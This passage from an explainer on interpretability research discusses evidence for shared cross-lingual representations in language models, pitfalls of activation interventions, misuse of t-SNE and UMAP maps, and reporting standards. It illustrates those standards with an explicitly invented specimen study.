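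Marinov and colleagues also published two-dimensional projections in which each language's words form a distinct cluster. When they added a language direction to the model's representation of a text, words in that language became steadily more likely as they increased the strength, but this gave only limited control over what the model wrote. The intervention therefore confirmed that the directions affect the next word, but not that language can be switched as cleanly as the clusters suggest. The plots also show single vocabulary items rather than activations for sentences, and all eight languages use the Latin alphabet.

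### How interventions can mislead

Strong interventions can push activations outside the range in which the network normally works. Suppose a unit computes max(0, v − 10), and v never exceeds 5 on real text, so the unit always outputs 0. If a researcher sets v to 20, the unit outputs 10 and may change the answer in every language. The experiment would then seem to prove a shared mechanism, even though the network never uses that unit on real text. This concern applies to Brinkmann and colleagues' features and to the sixfold strength in Claude 3.5 Haiku. It applies less to Dumas and colleagues' single copies, because the copied activations occurred naturally in one prompt, though their combination with a second prompt is new.

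An intervention can also change the output by means other than the representation being tested. Adding the vector for "red" to a model's activations for a blue image might make it answer "red" just by making that word more likely. Wu and colleagues tested for this in a model that handles both images and text, using images with two colours and changing the activations for only one. They counted a success only if the model named the new colour and still named the unchanged one correctly, which happened in over 80% of the 48 cases at the best layer. An experiment can also miss a real effect if the original information still reaches the output another way. In Dumas and colleagues' experiment, the concept reaches the last token over several layers, so they overwrote the word's activations at one layer and all later ones. Replacing them at only one layer might have left enough of the original word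 to produce the original answer.

Many of the samples are small or artificial. The 200 prompt pairs in the first patching experiment contain 41 source concepts, the translation experiment used 64 examples per setting, and the experiment on opposites in Claude 3.5 Haiku used a few prompts. Such experiments can show that a shared mechanism exists for these inputs, but they don't measure how much of a model's ordinary multilingual processing depends on it.

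### How much is shared

The evidence for a shared core is strong for simple words and common grammatical categories. Different teams changed different models in different ways, and activations or features from one language had the predicted effect in another. The first and last layers seem more specific to each language, but the boundaries vary. In Harrasse and colleagues' four-layer models, for instance, features were about equally multilingual at every layer.

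Copying a whole activation changed the output language cleanly in Llama 2, but adding a single direction gave little control in the models that Marinov and colleagues tested. These results may be compatible, because a whole activation carries everything the earlier layers have computed about the output language. The order in which language and concept appear also varies. Dumas and colleagues report that Fierro and colleagues found the opposite order when models recalled facts.

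Findings on grammar also seem to conflict. Brinkmann and colleagues found shared features for number, gender and tense, whereas Harrasse and colleagues found that the features for producing words like "the" were mostly specific to one language. A model could well recognise plurals the same way in every language and still need separate mechanisms to choose between "le", "la" and "les". The models in the two studies also differ greatly in size, so this explanation remains untested.

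The hardest disagreement is over whether the shared representation is English. The logit-lens results suggest that Llama 3 turns Chinese into English before it answers, but the same method found Chinese words in the middle layers of Baichuan 2, a model trained mostly on Chinese. It found no clear intermediate language in BLOOM, whose training text was more balanced, yet BLOOM's middle layers still represented translations more similarly than unrelated sentences. Together with the model trained without English, these results support a common space biased towards whichever language dominates the training text. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, this bias appears in the shared features for "large", which act more directly on the English word than on its French or Chinese equivalents.

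## What should a study that uses such a map report?

Published papers often omit information readers need to judge a map. *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* (Jeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 136 papers from visual analytics, the field that builds interactive tools for exploring data. t-SNE appeared in 75 of them and UMAP in 31. Across all methods, 44% of the papers gave no reason for the choice of method, and nearly all omitted settings such as the perplexity and the random seed.

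### How researchers misuse maps

Jeon and colleagues divide the uses of such maps into seven tasks. They consider t-SNE and UMAP suitable for finding a point's neighbours, outliers and clusters. For judging distances between points or clusters, the density of clusters, or the separation between known classes, they recommend PCA or multidimensional scaling (MDS), which tries to reproduce the original distances. They count a paper as misusing a method if it uses it for an unsuitable task.

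By this definition, t-SNE accounts for the most misuse, but UMAP is misused in the largest share of the papers that use it. PCA and MDS are misused in about half of the papers that use them. The pattern was similar in papers published after influential guides to t-SNE in 2016 and UMAP in 2019, so the warnings seem to have had little effect.

These counts measure how often researchers choose an unsuitable method, not how often they reach a false conclusion. The ratings are also coarse. Jeon and colleagues rate t-SNE and UMAP as the best methods for finding outliers, partly because of a user study, whereas Bergam and colleagues found that both methods can hide outliers. Two people classified the papers, and their initial agreement was only moderate (.62 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), though they later resolved their disagreements. The review doesn't cover studies of neural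 networks as a group, so the rate of misuse in those studies is unknown. But colouring a map by language to see how well the languages separate would count as misuse under the review's rules.

Jeon and colleagues interviewed 12 researchers who use these methods. Eight said they had adjusted the settings by hand to get a clear or attractive picture, and four had done so without understanding what the settings did. Three chose UMAP because they expected reviewers to criticise a less familiar method, and two had asked ChatGPT which method to use. Jeon and colleagues also interviewed eight specialists, five of whom blamed well-maintained software that makes t-SNE and UMAP much easier to run than the alternatives.

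Jeon and colleagues conclude that researchers know too little about these methods and have little motivation to learn more. The interviews support this, but they also suggest that incentives matter. A researcher who expects criticism for avoiding UMAP has a reason to use it even if they understand its limitations.

### Should software choose the map?

The most disputed part of the work is a proposal to automate the choice of method and settings. In the first version of the paper, Jeon, Park and colleagues (2025) suggested this with some reluctance. They imagined a program called VoyagerDR that would find the best method and settings for a given data set and task. They also raised the main objection themselves, that people who relied on the program might never learn to judge a map.

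The 2026 version drops VoyagerDR and calls for "human-centered automation". Software would handle repetitive configuration and warn about unsuitable settings, but the researcher would make the final choice. Jeon and colleagues say the right balance is still unknown.

Automation could reduce selective tuning, but only if the program optimises a suitable measure. A program that maximises the separation between languages would do what the eight researchers did by hand, only faster. Maximising the share of neighbours the map keeps would be safer, but it still wouldn't distinguish a faint cluster from a strong one.

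### What the specialists recommend

McInnes, Kobak, Hamprecht and 18 other specialists give 20 recommendations in *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*. They compare a map to a microscope because both can reveal something nobody was looking for. In their own work, maps revealed clusters of retracted papers in collections of abstracts. They also argue that publishing a map makes research more transparent, because few readers will download the data and explore it themselves.

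But they say that researchers should not base definitive scientific statements on a two- or three-dimensional map, or run further analyses on its coordinates. Damrich and Hamprecht similarly advise researchers to validate UMAP findings experimentally and never to take them at face value. However, *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (Cashman, Keller and colleagues, 2025) found that researchers in biology, chemistry, physics and business frequently use such plots to confirm hypotheses as well as to explore data.

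The two groups differ on how far to trust a well-chosen plot. Jeon and colleagues recommend matching the method to the task, optimising its settings against a quality score and then marking badly placed points. On this view, a PCA plot could be a reasonable tool for comparing distances between clusters. The 21 specialists would treat even that plot as a starting point. In one of their examples, a PCA plot of human genetic data, the first two components explained only 5.8% of the variance, and some groups that overlapped on the plot were separate along the third component.

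They also give different advice on settings. The specialists recommend trying several values of perplexity or n_neighbors, leaving most technical settings at their defaults and publishing the additional maps. For claims about neural networks, this seems safer than optimising a single map, because readers can see which features depend on the settings. Quality scores are also hard to interpret on their own, since we usually don't know the best score a map of the same data could achieve.

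### What an exploratory figure needs

Both sets of advice apply to any kind of data, so they leave out choices specific to neural networks, such as which layer to map. The items below add these choices, but they are a proposal, not an established standard.

A study should report the layer, the tokens, the pooling method, the distance measure and any centring, because each can change the result, as pooling did in the conflicting studies of multilingual BERT. If the researcher first reduces the activations with PCA, the study should also report the number of components and the share of variance they keep.

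The study should report the number of sentences per language, where they came from, how the researcher selected them and whether any were left out. Readers need these details to interpret the perplexity and judge whether genre or a few excluded sentences could explain the pattern.

A study should report the software version, settings, starting layout and seed so that someone else can redraw the map. It should spell out default settings too, because some t-SNE programs start from random positions by default and others from a PCA plot. Specialists give an example sentence for UMAP that names the package, its version, the default minimum distance and an n_neighbors value of 50.

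A study should also say how many maps the researcher drew and how they chose the published one. Twelve layers, two kinds of pooling, three perplexities and five seeds give 360 possible maps. If only one in a hundred showed a striking pattern by chance, the researcher could still expect to find three or four. Including a page of the other maps lets readers check whether the published one is typical.

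The order in which points are drawn affects how mixed the colours look. If a program draws all the French points last, they can cover the English ones and make a mixed region look entirely French. Drawing the points in random order avoids this. The specialists also recommend using the same scale in both directions and removing the axis marks, which suggest that distances on the map are measurable. Colouring the same map by sentence length or source is also useful, because either may explain the clusters better than language does.

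This is enough for a figure used to raise a question. Its caption can say that the map suggests a separation between languages at layer 8, but not that the network separates them.

### What a conclusion needs

A study should state exactly whether the network's representations of different languages overlap, are aligned or are used in the same way, since each claim requires a different test. For example, "At layer 8, French sentences lie closer to their English translations than to unrelated French sentences" is specific enough to be shown false, while "The network has a shared multilingual space" is too vague to test. If the idea came from looking at a map, the study should report this and test the idea on new sentences, because the pattern in the original ones may be due to chance.

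For a claim about overlap, the study should report neighbour mixing in both the full activations and the map, so that readers can see whether the map distorts it. This takes little compute, since 5,000 sentences have only about 12.5 million pairwise distances. The study should also report a silhouette score to show how strong the separation is.

With parallel sentences, each sentence's own translations are best left out of its neighbour list. With five languages, a sentence's 15 nearest neighbours might be its four translations and 11 sentences in its own language. Mixing would then be 4/15, or .27, although none of the unrelated neighbours is in another language. Sentence matching can measure the closeness of translations separately.

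A study that claims alignment should report a linear measure of it and the value that measure would take by chance. With 1,000 sentences, a mean squared canonical correlation of .77 would be expected by chance if the canonical correlation analysis used all 768 directions, but it would be strong evidence of alignment if the analysis used only 20.

The study also needs a control, because a better-than-chance result doesn't show that the network has learned anything about meaning. Translations share names and numbers and tend to have similar lengths, and even an untrained network with the same design can reflect these similarities. Comparing it with the trained network shows what training added. English paraphrases, as in Wu's study, give an upper reference point.

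A study that claims the network uses a shared representation needs an intervention, because maps and correlations can't test that claim. It should report the layer, the strength of the change, the number of prompts and the failures, along with the effects of two comparison vectors, one random and one from the same language.

### A specimen report

The study below is invented, including all its results. It asks about one layer of a network that predicts hidden words.

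| Item | Entry in the invented study |
|---|---|
| Question | Do five languages overlap at layer 8, or are they only aligned? |
| Activations | Output of layer 8 of 12; average over all tokens except special ones; 768 numbers; Euclidean distance; no centring for the map |
| Choice of layer | Highest sentence-matching accuracy on 500 other sentences |
| Sentences | 1,000 random sentences from a collection of 3,000 news sentences, each in English, French, Russian, Hindi and Swahili; no exclusions |
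| Published map | t-SNE in scikit-learn 1.5.0; perplexity 30; PCA start; seed 1; other settings at their defaults |
| All maps | 18 in total: perplexities of 10, 30 and 100, each with one PCA start and five random starts |
| Rule for choosing the map | Perplexity 30 with a PCA start, fixed before drawing |
| Neighbour mixing | 15 nearest neighbours in all 768 dimensions, not counting translations |
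| Linear measure | Mean squared canonical correlation on 20 principal components per language, which keep 58% of the variance |
| Control | The same network with random weights |
| Intervention | None, so no claim about shared use |

The reference values follow from these numbers. Once its own translations are excluded, each sentence has 999 possible neighbours in its own language and 3,996 in the other four. If language had no influence, the share of neighbours from other languages would be 3,996/4,995, or .80. In sentence matching, the translation is one of 1,000 sentences in the target language, so a guess would be right with a probability of .001. For the linear measure, the chance level is 20/999, or about .02.

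Now suppose that the study could have produced either of two sets of results:

| Measure | Reference value | Untrained network | Pattern A | Pattern B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing on the map | .80 (full mixing) | .05 | .06 | .06 |
| Mixing in the activations | .80 (full mixing) | .10 | .12 | .12 |
| Mixing after subtracting language means | .80 (full mixing) | .22 | .74 | .25 |
| Sentence matching | .001 (chance) | .05 | .88 | .07 |
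| Mean squared canonical correlation | .02 (chance) | .09 | .70 | .11 |

Both patterns would give a map with five separate clusters. The separation is real in both cases, because mixing is also low in the activations. A reader with only the map would draw the same conclusion from either pattern.

In pattern A, subtracting the language means raises mixing from .12 to .74, close to the .80 expected if language had no influence. The offsets therefore account for most of the separation. Sentence matching and the canonical correlation are also far above both chance and the untrained network. The study could conclude:

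> At layer 8, the five languages are largely aligned but do not overlap. A roughly constant offset for each language explains most of the separation on the map. The results do not show whether later layers use the languages in the same way.

In pattern B, subtracting the means hardly helps. Sentence matching succeeds 70 times as often as guessing, which sounds impressive, but the untrained network does nearly as well. The correlation is also only slightly higher than in the untrained network. A suitable conclusion would be:

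> At layer 8, the five languages do not overlap, and constant offsets explain little of the separation. The 20 largest components of each language show little more linear correspondence than those in an untrained network. The results do not rule out a nonlinear match or one in smaller components.

Pattern B does not establish that the network processes each language separately, because the 20 components leave out 42% of the variance and later layers might depend on the omitted variance. Normformer's low CKA scores could be misread in the same way.

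The averages in the table could also hide an exception. Five languages form ten pairs, and the average correlation of .70 in pattern A could come from averages of .86 for the six pairs without Swahili and .46 for the four with it. In that case, the claim that the five languages are largely aligned would be too strong, and the conclusion should describe Swahili separately. The study should therefore publish the score for every pair.

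To claim shared use in pattern A, the researchers would need another experiment. For example, they could calculate the average difference between English activations for plural and singular subjects, then add it at layer 8 while the network predicts a hidden French verb. Suppose this changes the verb from singular to plural in 61% of 200 sentences, compared with 68% for a vector from French and 3% for a random vector of the same length. The researchers could then claim that later layers respond to a direction for grammatical number that English and French largely share. They still couldn't claim this for Hindi, or for the rest of what a sentence means.
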